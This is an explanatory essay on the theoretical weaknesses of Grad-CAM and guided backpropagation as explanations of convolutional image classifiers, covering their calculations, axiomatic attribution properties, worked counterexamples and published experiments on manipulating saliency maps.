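# Theoretical objections to Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation as explanations of convolutional networks

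## What do Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation compute, and what were they said to show?

Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation are two methods for making heat maps from convolutional neural networks. A heat map (or saliency map) is an array of numbers in the shape of the image, meant to show which parts of the image mattered to the network's output. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog and the class "tiger cat", Grad-CAM typically produces a soft blob over the cat, while guided backpropagation produces something closer to a pencil drawing of both animals.

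Both methods work on an already trained network and need little more computation than classifying the image. People use the resulting maps to check what a network relies on, such as whether a classifier of doctors and nurses goes by uniform or hairstyle. Critics object that guided backpropagation mostly reproduces the input image regardless of the class being explained, and that Grad-CAM can highlight regions the network did not use. Both objections depend on small details of how the maps are calculated, so this section describes the calculations first.

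### The network and its gradient

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small block of learned weights (a filter, often 3 × 3) slides across the grid from the layer below. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds the products. Each filter produces a grid of results called a feature map, and the numbers in it are called activations. The next step is nearly always a ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Many networks also shrink the grids by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

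VGG-16, a network used in much of this literature, converts a 224 × 224 image into 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells each. The remaining layers, called the classifier head, turn these maps into one score (or logit) per class. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The heat maps here start from the class score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

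The gradient of a class score with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient in one pass from the score back to the image, applying the chain rule layer by layer. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, so anyone who can train a network can also compute this gradient.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into a heat map. If the score were a linear function of the image, its weights would tell directly how much each pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

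$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map, which is the plain gradient, shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels at each pixel. Large values mark the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, but that is a guess about networks and photographs and does not follow from the derivative.

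### Three ways back through a ReLU

Plain gradient maps look like static. Two other methods give cleaner pictures, and both differ from the plain gradient in what they do at each ReLU on the way back. Let $z$ be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that arrives from above on the backward pass. The signal that continues downwards is

- plain gradient: $R \cdot \mathbb{1}[z > 0]$
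- DeconvNet: $R \cdot \mathbb{1}[R > 0]$
- guided backpropagation: $R \cdot \mathbb{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R > 0]$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The plain gradient blocks the signal at units that were off. DeconvNet blocks it wherever it is negative, whether the unit was on or off. Guided backpropagation applies both tests. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, call the test on $z$ the forward ReLU and the test on $R$ the backward ReLU.

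A toy network illustrates the difference. Its input is an image of two pixels, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and its three hidden units compute $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$. After the ReLUs, the class score is 2 times the first unit, minus 3 times the second, plus 4 times the third, which is 2·3 − 3·1 + 4·0 = 3.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU | 3 | 1 | −1 | | |
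| Signal arriving from the score | 2 | −3 | 4 | | |
| Plain gradient | 2 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| DeconvNet | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Raising pixel 1 from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score from 3 to 2.9, as the plain gradient of −1 predicts. DeconvNet's numbers include a signal through unit 3, which was off and added nothing to the score. Guided backpropagation gives both pixels +2, although brightening pixel 1 lowers the score. It produces this result by dropping unit 2, which was on and was lowering the score.

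Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed the DeconvNet procedure to find out what a single feature map responds to. They kept one activation, set the rest of its layer to zero and ran the network in reverse. Each step down undoes the pooling (using a record of where each maximum had been), applies a ReLU and then filters with the flipped weights. They included the ReLU because feature maps in these networks are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of one shouldn't be negative either. Their argument for the backward ReLU did not involve class scores.

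Zeiler and Fergus said that the result shows "what input pattern originally caused a given activation". They also used the pictures to find faults in the first two layers of a leading network, then improved both the features and the accuracy by using smaller filters and a smaller stride.

Guided backpropagation came a year later, as a by-product of a paper on network design. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling. DeconvNet relies on a record of the maxima, and without one it failed to produce recognisable structure for higher layers. Adding the forward ReLU mask solved this, since the pattern of active units ties the picture to the particular image. Blocking negative signals also makes sense for their purpose, because they wanted to see what excites a unit, and negative signals come from neurons that dampen it.

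Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that guided backpropagation does not compute "a true gradient but rather an imputed version". They claimed that it produces "sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions", and supported this by putting pictures side by side. They applied the method to inner units and to the strongest activation just before the softmax. A reader could easily take the picture for that activation as the reason for the classification, but the paper does not test that reading. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still names relatively high resolution as the main strength of DeconvNet and guided backpropagation.

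### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM descends from a different idea, which starts at the top of the network and never goes down to the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, looked at networks with an unusually simple classifier head. Such a network replaces each of its last feature maps by the map's mean (global average pooling), and a single linear layer turns the means into class scores. Write $f_k(p)$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at cell $p$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum and set the bias to zero, so that

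$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_p f_k(p) = \sum_p \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c f_k(p)}_{M_c(p)}$$

Swapping the order of the two sums gives an inner sum, $M_c(p)$, called the class activation map (CAM). Its values add up exactly to the class score, so each cell's value is that cell's contribution to the score.

This heat map has a clearer meaning than most, though that meaning applies only to cells of the last layer. Stretching the grid over the photograph adds the assumption that each cell's activation comes from the pixels underneath it, but in a deep network each cell draws on a wide window of the image.

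The other drawback was that most popular networks had several fully connected layers in the head, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with pooling and retrain on 1.3 million images. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. AlexNet's accuracy fell more. Its error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two convolutional layers to bring it back down to 44.9%.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to modify the network's architecture. A network with a complicated head has no single weight connecting a feature map to a class, so the method uses the gradient instead.

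1. Run the image through the network, pick a class $c$, and backpropagate its score $y^c$ only as far as the last convolutional layer. This gives a derivative $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$.
2. Average the derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each map. The average is the map's weight: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
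3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero, which gives $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.
5. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring cells.

Suppose there are two feature maps of four cells each. The first has activations 4, 1, 0, 0 and derivatives 3, 1, 0, 0, so its weight, the average of the derivatives, is 1. The second has activations 0, 2, 0, 3 and derivatives of −1 everywhere, so its weight is −1. The weighted sum is 4, −1, 0, −3, and after clipping only the first cell is nonzero. The averaging discards the differences between cells in the first map's derivatives, and the later variant HiResCAM omits this step. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*,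 therefore describe Grad-CAM as a variation on multiplying gradient by input, applied at the last convolutional layer after averaging the gradient.

On a network with a pooling head, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, apart from the clipping. Selvaraju and colleagues state in their main text that the two sets of weights are equal, but their appendix derives equality up to a constant factor of $1/Z$. The factor comes from writing the pooling as a mean instead of a sum, and rescaling the map for display removes it. With other heads, the weights are what the paper calls a "partial linearization" of the layers above, and the map is no longer guaranteed to add up to the score.

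Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative values in the Grad-CAM map because, they say, these cells probably belong to other categories in the image. As evidence, they report that a box drawn around the brightest region failed to find the right object 59.65% of the time with clipping and 74.98% without it. Taking absolute values of the derivatives lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, and using the guided backpropagation rule lowered it to 59.14%. They kept the true gradient anyway, since absolute values made the maps look a bit worse and the guided rule made them less specific to the class. They therefore chose the design by how well the maps found objects and how they looked, and neither criterion shows that a cell with a negative value was unimportant to the score.

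Guided Grad-CAM is the pixel-by-pixel product of the enlarged Grad-CAM map and the guided backpropagation map. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a shorter paper also titled *Grad-CAM*, combine the two because they want a visual explanation to be both high-resolution and "class-discriminative", meaning that it locates the chosen category. Guided backpropagation wasn't class-discriminative, since its pictures for the boxer dog and the tiger cat were, in their word, "indistinguishable". Grad-CAM wasn't high-resolution, since a 14 × 14 map is too coarse to show stripes. The product has both properties. But the Grad-CAM map is smooth, so it only brightens or dims regions of the guided backpropagation map, and the fine detail within them comes almost entirely from guided backpropagation. If that detail would have looked the same for any class, multiplying it by the Grad-CAM map doesn't turn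 it into a reason for the chosen class.

It is also odd that neither demand concerns the network, since a good image-segmentation program with no access to the classifier could satisfy both. However, Selvaraju and colleagues treated faithfulness as a separate matter and tested it by comparing their maps with the effect of covering parts of the image.

### Why the methods spread

Grad-CAM had several practical advantages in 2016. It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. A rival approach, which also goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network for each patch. Selvaraju and colleagues estimated that Grad-CAM took an order of magnitude less computation. Grad-CAM also required no changes to the network, so VGG-16 kept its classification error of 30.38%, while the version rebuilt for CAM had 33.40%. The two methods located objects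 about equally well. Grad-CAM's localization error was 56.51% against CAM's 57.20% when only the top prediction counted, and 46.41% against 45.14% when any of the top five did. Any differentiable output can replace the class score, so the same code worked for networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find bias in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images of each. The network did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the totals the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. The maps helped find a real fault, which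 the training data independently confirmed. This supports using Grad-CAM as a source of hunches, but it is weaker support for trusting a map that nobody checks. The paper also supported Grad-CAM with studies that compared how well human raters could judge networks from different maps.

### Three readings of a heat map

A bright region can mean that the object is there, that the score is sensitive to changes there, or that the evidence for the score came from there. The original papers use these meanings interchangeably. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the ability to "localize the target category in the image". They justify the clipping by referring to pixels "whose intensity should be increased in order to increase" the score. For question answering, they say the map shows "image evidence that supports the answer". Arras and colleagues draw the same distinctions when they criticise earlier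 evaluations. They argue that an explanation should account for the current decision, but that the usual tests measure either how the output changes under perturbation or how well the map finds an object.

When a network relies on context, some of the evidence for its prediction lies outside the object it names. Arras and colleagues recall classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that reported a herd of sheep in a lush, hilly landscape that contained none. A correct map of the evidence for "sheep" would have to highlight the grass. The doctor–nurse network is a milder case, in which a map that outlined the whole nurse would have hidden the problem.

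Sensitivity and evidence differ even without context. In the toy network above, the score near the given image equals $-x_1 + 5x_2$, so the sensitivities of the two pixels are −1 and 5. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, their contributions are −2 and 5, which add up to the score of 3. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the general point that a gradient map explains a variation of the function, not its value. For a picture of a rooster, the map shows which pixels to change to raise or lower the network's rooster score, not what made the network classify the picture as a rooster.

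An experiment in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a trained network. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy on the test images barely changed. Yet the plain gradient was not zero on the patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that such maps can be untruthful. But the derivative is correct, since the score would shift a little if someone altered the patch. The map is misleading only to someone who takes it to show what was useful for telling the classes apart.

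The same result can count for or against a method, depending on which reading is chosen. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave the class "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" less than one in a quadrillion. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still fell on the cat, which they counted as robustness. It is robustness if the goal is to find the cat, but the map doesn't help explain why the network answered "airliner".

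## What would make a heat map a correct explanation?

Researchers call a heat map plausible if it agrees with what a person would point to, and faithful if it reflects what the network computed. The Grad-CAM map that stayed on the cat while the network answered "airliner" located the cat correctly, but that doesn't show that it explained the network's answer. Plausible maps are often faithful too, since a good classifier of cats mostly relies on the cat. But people most need an explanation when a network has learned a shortcut, and in that case a map that highlights the object a person would point to doesn't reflect what the network computed.

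Researchers often score heat maps by comparing them with boxes that people have drawn around the objects. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, object that this confuses plausibility with faithfulness, because a map can match the box perfectly even though the network relied on something outside it. Faithfulness is much harder to check. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) point out in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that comparing a map with the truth would require full knowledge of how the network reaches its decisions, which would make the map unnecessary.

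Suppose a map for the class "sheep" highlights the grass. Either the network relies on the grass, which is a fault in the network, or the map is wrong. Erasing the grass and checking whether the score falls can't settle which, because a photograph with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the score might fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between errors in the network, errors in the map and side effects of editing the image.

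Researchers wrote down properties that a heat map should have for any network, and looked for proofs that a method has them or for counterexamples. One counterexample shows that a method lacks a property, but not how often the failure happens in trained networks.

### Four formal properties

Sundararajan and colleagues treat a heat map as a way of dividing up credit. Let $F$ be the network's output as a function of its inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, which for an image are the pixel values. To say how much credit a pixel deserves, one has to say what the image is compared with, so they also choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as an all-black image. The map assigns a number $a_i$ to each input. They ask for the following:

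- Sensitivity (a): if $x$ and $x'$ differ in a single input and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, that input gets a nonzero value.
- Sensitivity (b): if $F$ does not depend on an input at all, that input gets zero.
- Completeness: the values add up to the change in output, $\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs for every input get identical maps.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" introduced implementation invariance. Two earlier methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, were already designed to satisfy completeness. They pass the score back through the network and split it among the inputs. Sensitivity (b) comes from the economics of cost sharing, where $F$ is the cost of a joint project, the $x_i$ are the participants' demands, and a participant whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing.

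Completeness gives the numbers a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says it grounds the meaning of their size and sign. For example, a value of 0.2 means that the pixel accounts for 0.2 units of the change in the network's output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) likewise calls the result a complete accounting of the change. Sundararajan and colleagues say that completeness implies sensitivity (a), but this follows only if pixels equal to their baseline values get nothing. Otherwise a map could credit the whole change to a pixel that stayed the same.

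A large network usually has more weights than it needs, so different weight values can produce the same function, and the random starting point may determine which values training reaches. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance because they consider it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which values those happen to be.

None of the three methods has all four properties. For Grad-CAM, the inputs in this table are the cells of the last feature maps, because the method doesn't propagate gradients back to the pixels.

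| | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | no | no | no |
| Sensitivity (b) | yes | no | no |
| Completeness | no | no | no |
| Implementation invariance | yes | no | no |

### The plain gradient and saturation

The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance because a derivative depends only on the function, and it satisfies sensitivity (b) because the derivative with respect to an irrelevant input is zero. However, it can misrepresent how much an input contributed to the output.

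Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a function of one input, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993. The entire rise is due to $x$, since it is the only input. But the derivative, $5e^{-5x}$, falls from 5 at $x = 0$ to only 0.034 at $x = 1$, where the curve has flattened, which is known as saturation. A gradient map computed at $x = 1$ therefore understates the input's contribution by a factor of almost 30. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the input is 1.

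Here the gradient is tiny but not zero, so it violates completeness but technically satisfies sensitivity (a). Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the gradient violates sensitivity (a) too, using a one-unit ReLU network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is exactly zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

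Something similar can happen when an image contains more evidence than the network needs. Suppose the output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ indicate a dog's left and right ear. If both equal 1, either ear alone would be enough, so a small change to either doesn't affect the output. The gradient is then zero for both ears, even though together they are the whole reason for the output.

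As with the random patches in the CIFAR-10 photographs, the derivative is correct, and the failure is an objection only to reading the map as evidence for the score. The plain gradient is well defined and has a known meaning, which is harder to say of guided backpropagation.

### Guided backpropagation on equal functions

Take two functions of a single input:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

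The two functions are equal everywhere. When $x$ is positive, the left-hand unit of $g$ outputs $x$ and the other outputs zero. When $x$ is negative, the left-hand unit outputs zero and the other outputs $-x$, which the minus sign turns back into $x$. ReLU networks need some construction like this to carry a number that can be negative, because a single ReLU would set negative values to zero.

At $x = -2$, $f$ and $g$ both output −2 and both have derivative 1. Since $f$ has no ReLU, guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient and gives 1. The calculation for $g$ is as follows.

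| | Unit computing ReLU(x) | Unit computing ReLU(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU | −2 | 2 |
| Signal arriving from the output | 1 | −1 |
| Plain gradient lets through | 0 | −1 |
| Guided backpropagation lets through | 0 | 0 |
| Weight from the input to the unit | 1 | −1 |

The plain gradient keeps the −1 and multiplies it by the weight −1, which gives the correct derivative of 1. Guided backpropagation discards the −1, so its map is 0. Guided backpropagation therefore fails implementation invariance, because networks that compute the same function get different maps. It also fails sensitivity (a), because moving $x$ from a baseline of 0 to −2 changes the output of $g$ from 0 to −2, yet the only input gets an attribution of 0.

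The function $f(x) = x$ can be written as a ReLU network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10) - 10$, whenever $x$ is above −10, which covers any reasonable range of pixel values. Guided backpropagation gives this network 1 throughout that range, since its unit is always on and receives a positive signal. Image classifiers also commonly receive negative inputs, because the average brightness is subtracted from the pixels first, which makes dark pixels negative.

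The counterexample in the appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues has two inputs:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

With $x_1 = 3$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 cuts the output from 2 to 1. Yet guided backpropagation gives $x_2$ zero for every possible input, because it discards negative signals and the signal reaching $x_2$'s unit is never positive. Although this example is in the paper's appendix, the main text gives a different reason for the failure, that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet pass a signal only through units that are on. But the plain gradient does this too, and DeconvNet ignores whether a unit is on.

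Leaving out $x_2$ is defensible in the two-input case, because Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what excites a unit and $x_2$ only ever lowers the output. The defence doesn't extend to $g$. At $x = -2$, raising $x$ raises the output because it weakens a unit that was lowering the output. The two negative effects combine into a positive one, but guided backpropagation drops the signal at the first negative effect, so it also misses inputs that support the output. Trained networks contain negative weights in practically every layer, so chains of negative effects are common.

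The rule can also err in the opposite direction, by giving a nonzero value to an input that has no effect on the output, which violates sensitivity (b). For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always zero. But for positive $x$, guided backpropagation keeps the signal through the unit with the plus sign, drops the signal through the unit with the minus sign, and gives the input a value of 1.

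### Grad-CAM and the position of zero

Grad-CAM uses true gradients, so it avoids the problem of discarded signals. But it removes negative values at the end, which is a significant weakness if the zero point of a feature map is arbitrary.

In the earlier example with two feature maps of four cells, the activations were 4, 1, 0, 0 in map 1 and 0, 2, 0, 3 in map 2. The derivatives were 3, 1, 0, 0 in map 1 and −1 in every cell of map 2. If the classifier head is a single linear layer with these derivatives as its weights and a bias of zero, the score is 3·4 + 1·1 − 2 − 3 = 8. Grad-CAM's weights are still 1 and −1, and only the first cell is nonzero after clipping.

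Adding 2 to every cell of map 1 raises the head's weighted total by 2·(3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 8, so lowering the head's bias by 8 restores the old score. This works for every image, since the correction doesn't depend on the activations, and for every class if each class gets its own correction. The derivatives and the weights Grad-CAM computes from them stay the same, but every cell of Grad-CAM's weighted sum goes up by 2. Adding 4 to every cell of map 2 instead, and raising the bias by 16, lowers every cell of that sum by 4.

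| | Change to the bias | Score | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 8 | 4, −1, 0, −3 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 added to map 1 | −8 | 8 | 6, 1, 2, −1 | 6, 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 added to map 2 | +16 | 8 | 0, −5, −4, −7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

So three networks that give the same output for every image produce a map with one bright cell, a map with three, and a blank one. In general, adding a constant $d$ to feature map $k$ shifts the weighted sum by $\alpha_k^c d$ at every cell, where $\alpha_k^c$ is Grad-CAM's weight for that map and class. This shift can change which cells stay positive and which the ReLU sets to zero.

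Such networks can be built from standard parts. An extra convolutional layer with 1 × 1 filters can copy each feature map and add a positive bias. The ReLU that follows leaves the shifted maps unchanged, because the copied values were never negative. Grad-CAM then uses the shifted maps when applied to this new last layer.

Sarpong and Commey say that Grad-CAM has implementation invariance if the network uses global average pooling, but that condition isn't sufficient. In a network with this pooling, adding $d$ to a feature map raises its mean by $d$, and the final layer's bias can cancel that increase too.

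The same example shows the other failures. The original map adds up to 4, but the score it is supposed to explain is 8, and empty feature maps score 0. Two clipped cells affected the score, and erasing the fourth cell would raise it by 3, but the map shows them as zero. A nonlinear head, such as the one in VGG-16, can also saturate, which shrinks Grad-CAM's weights for the reason given above. This can't happen with a pooling head, because the score is a linear function of the feature maps. Grad-CAM can also violate sensitivity (b), because averaging the gradient can give a positive value to a cell that doesn't affect the score.

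CAM has a related problem, even though it uses the classifier's weights instead of gradients. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that adding the same constant to all the class scores doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Adding $C$ to every cell of every class's map therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes CAM's usual display, which drops negative values and divides by the maximum. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes a more damaging variant. Adding a constant $\delta$ to the weights that connect one feature map to all the classes raises all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, but the heat map gets brighter wherever that feature is active.

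These two arguments define "the same network" slightly differently from above, because they let the class scores change and keep only the probabilities fixed. Someone who wants to explain the score can fairly object that the networks compute different functions, but the objection fails if the aim is to explain the network's answers, which are the probabilities. Starting Grad-CAM from the logarithm of the probability would stop these score changes from affecting the map, since anything added equally to every class score cancels out. The map would then show what favours the class over its rivals, which is narrower than evidence for the class.

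A uniform shift is easy to correct by rescaling the map, without clipping, so that the lowest cell is 0 and the highest is 1. Kim, Choe and colleagues accept this repair but note that it doesn't restore the other properties. The lowest cell now gets zero whether or not the output depends on it, and the sum of the values still has no meaning. Rescaling also doesn't undo the change in *Beyond Softmax*, which adds different amounts to different cells. And Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located the right object much less often without clipping.

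In an ordinary network, zero in a feature map means that the filter found nothing at that place. Training doesn't normally add large constants to feature maps, so the clipped map will often be sensible. But the boundary of the bright region still depends on a convention inside the network that the network's behaviour doesn't constrain. A reader should therefore be careful about concluding that a place just outside the region played no part.

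### Shifted inputs and retrained networks

One can also add a constant to the network's input and cancel it in the first-layer biases. Kindermans and colleagues tried this with a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They made a copy of the network for pixel values between −1 and 0. If $m$ is the constant added to the input, here −1, the copy only needs each first-layer bias changed from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$, where $w$ holds the unit's weights. All the activations are then the same in both networks, and so is the accuracy of 98.3%. Kindermans and colleagues require the heat map to stay the same too, and call this property input invariance.

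The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Gradient times input failed because the shift changes the input by which the gradient is multiplied. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the image, failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard instead of a uniform constant, the dark baseline failed too. By adding a hand-drawn cat, they made several methods display a cat as the explanation for a digit.

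The test did not include Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM must pass it, because the two networks have identical activations and gradients from the first layer upwards and Grad-CAM uses nothing below the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM has its own version of the problem at a higher layer.

These results are weaker evidence against the failing methods than the cat example makes them seem. An all-zero baseline is a black image when pixels range from 0 to 1, but a white one when they range from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients gave different maps because it compared the image with black in one case and white in the other. Shifting the baseline along with the image would have removed the difference. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* accordingly requires that the map not change if the image and baseline are shifted or stretched together and the network compensates. Still, few people who run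 a standard tool with its default baseline think about how the pixels were encoded.

Passing is also weak evidence. Guided backpropagation passes because it depends on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that such methods would fail if the two networks had different weights, even with identical predictions. The functions $f$ and $g$ above are an example.

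All the examples so far involve networks that someone built by hand to be equal. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) instead retrained three standard full-sized classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The maps changed drastically, while accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, fell by only about 2%. Top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct when the right class is among the network's top five, fell by about 1%. Some of the retrained networks produced maps that highlighted the border of the picture. Others swapped the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture.

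The affected methods included Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation. The changes held across the whole validation set, and altering a network to make one method's maps misleading often made the other methods' maps misleading too. Heo and colleagues imagine a company that submits an income-prediction model to a regulator. If the model relies on race, the company could retrain it until the map no longer shows this, and the regulator would see good accuracy and a harmless-looking explanation.

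The retrained networks must compute different functions, because the plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance and its maps still changed. The experiment therefore doesn't strictly violate the property, but it shows how little the property protects against. Adding $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change its derivative by as much as 10. Two networks can thus perform almost identically on a test set and have very different gradients. Some of the retrained networks may also have come to use different parts of the image, in which case a changed map would be partly right. Equal accuracy can't show whether they did. The difference hardly matters to a regulator, since a map supplied by an interested party is poor evidence either way.

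### How binding are these properties?

The choice of these four properties is open to dispute. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which properties one prefers, and they cite a theorem that no method can have every desirable property at once. Even a method with all four properties leaves some choices open, such as the baseline in Integrated Gradients. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½ if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ if the baseline is (1, 0). Both attributions are complete, and each is correct for its own baseline.

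Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to that point. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

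The four properties can expose a bad method, but a method can satisfy all of them and still produce an uninformative map. One such method divides the change in output equally among all the inputs that the function depends on. The shares add up to the change, so the method is complete. An irrelevant input gets nothing, and an input that changes the output by itself gets a share, so the method has both forms of sensitivity. It also has implementation invariance, because it refers only to the function. But in an image classifier practically every pixel has some effect, so the map is a uniform grey.

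Linearity, another property on the list of Sundararajan and colleagues, rules out the grey rectangle. It requires the map for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their maps. However, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think that the list then becomes too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth function, any method with completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity gives

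$$\nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{a remainder}$$

where $x_0$ is any chosen point and $\odot$ means multiplying input by input. If the function is linear, the remainder vanishes and only gradient times input is left, measured from the baseline. They bound the remainder by a quantity that grows with the function's curvature, on the further assumption that similar functions get similar maps. In their view, known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to act as an edge detector, may therefore carry over to every method that obeys these rules.

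The theorem is correct, but it seems to me to have little bearing on real image classifiers. In the saturation example, completeness requires a value of 0.993, while gradient times input gives 0.034. The two differ so much because the curve bends sharply, and the theorem allows for this by letting the remainder be large. The bound also grows with the number of inputs, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528. Taimeskhanov and Garreau make a stronger point when they observe that the field has no consensus on what a correct explanation is. Their alternative keeps linearity, defines the map by hand for very simple functions and builds all other maps from those, so someone still has to choose what counts as correct for the simple functions.

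A more basic objection to implementation invariance is that someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer may want different maps for networks that reach the same answer in different ways. On that view, it is acceptable for Grad-CAM's maps to depend on a network's internals. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the cases above, because adding a constant in one layer and subtracting it in the next doesn't change how a network recognises a cat.

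Insisting on the properties also has drawbacks. Kim, Choe and colleagues designed a network whose map values are probabilities that add up to the probability of the class, and it classified images less accurately than the usual kind. For many purposes, the properties aren't worth the loss of accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues' map of the doctor–nurse network was useful even though Grad-CAM has none of the four properties. Despite their criticism, Kindermans and colleagues still consider heat maps valuable for building intuition about a network.

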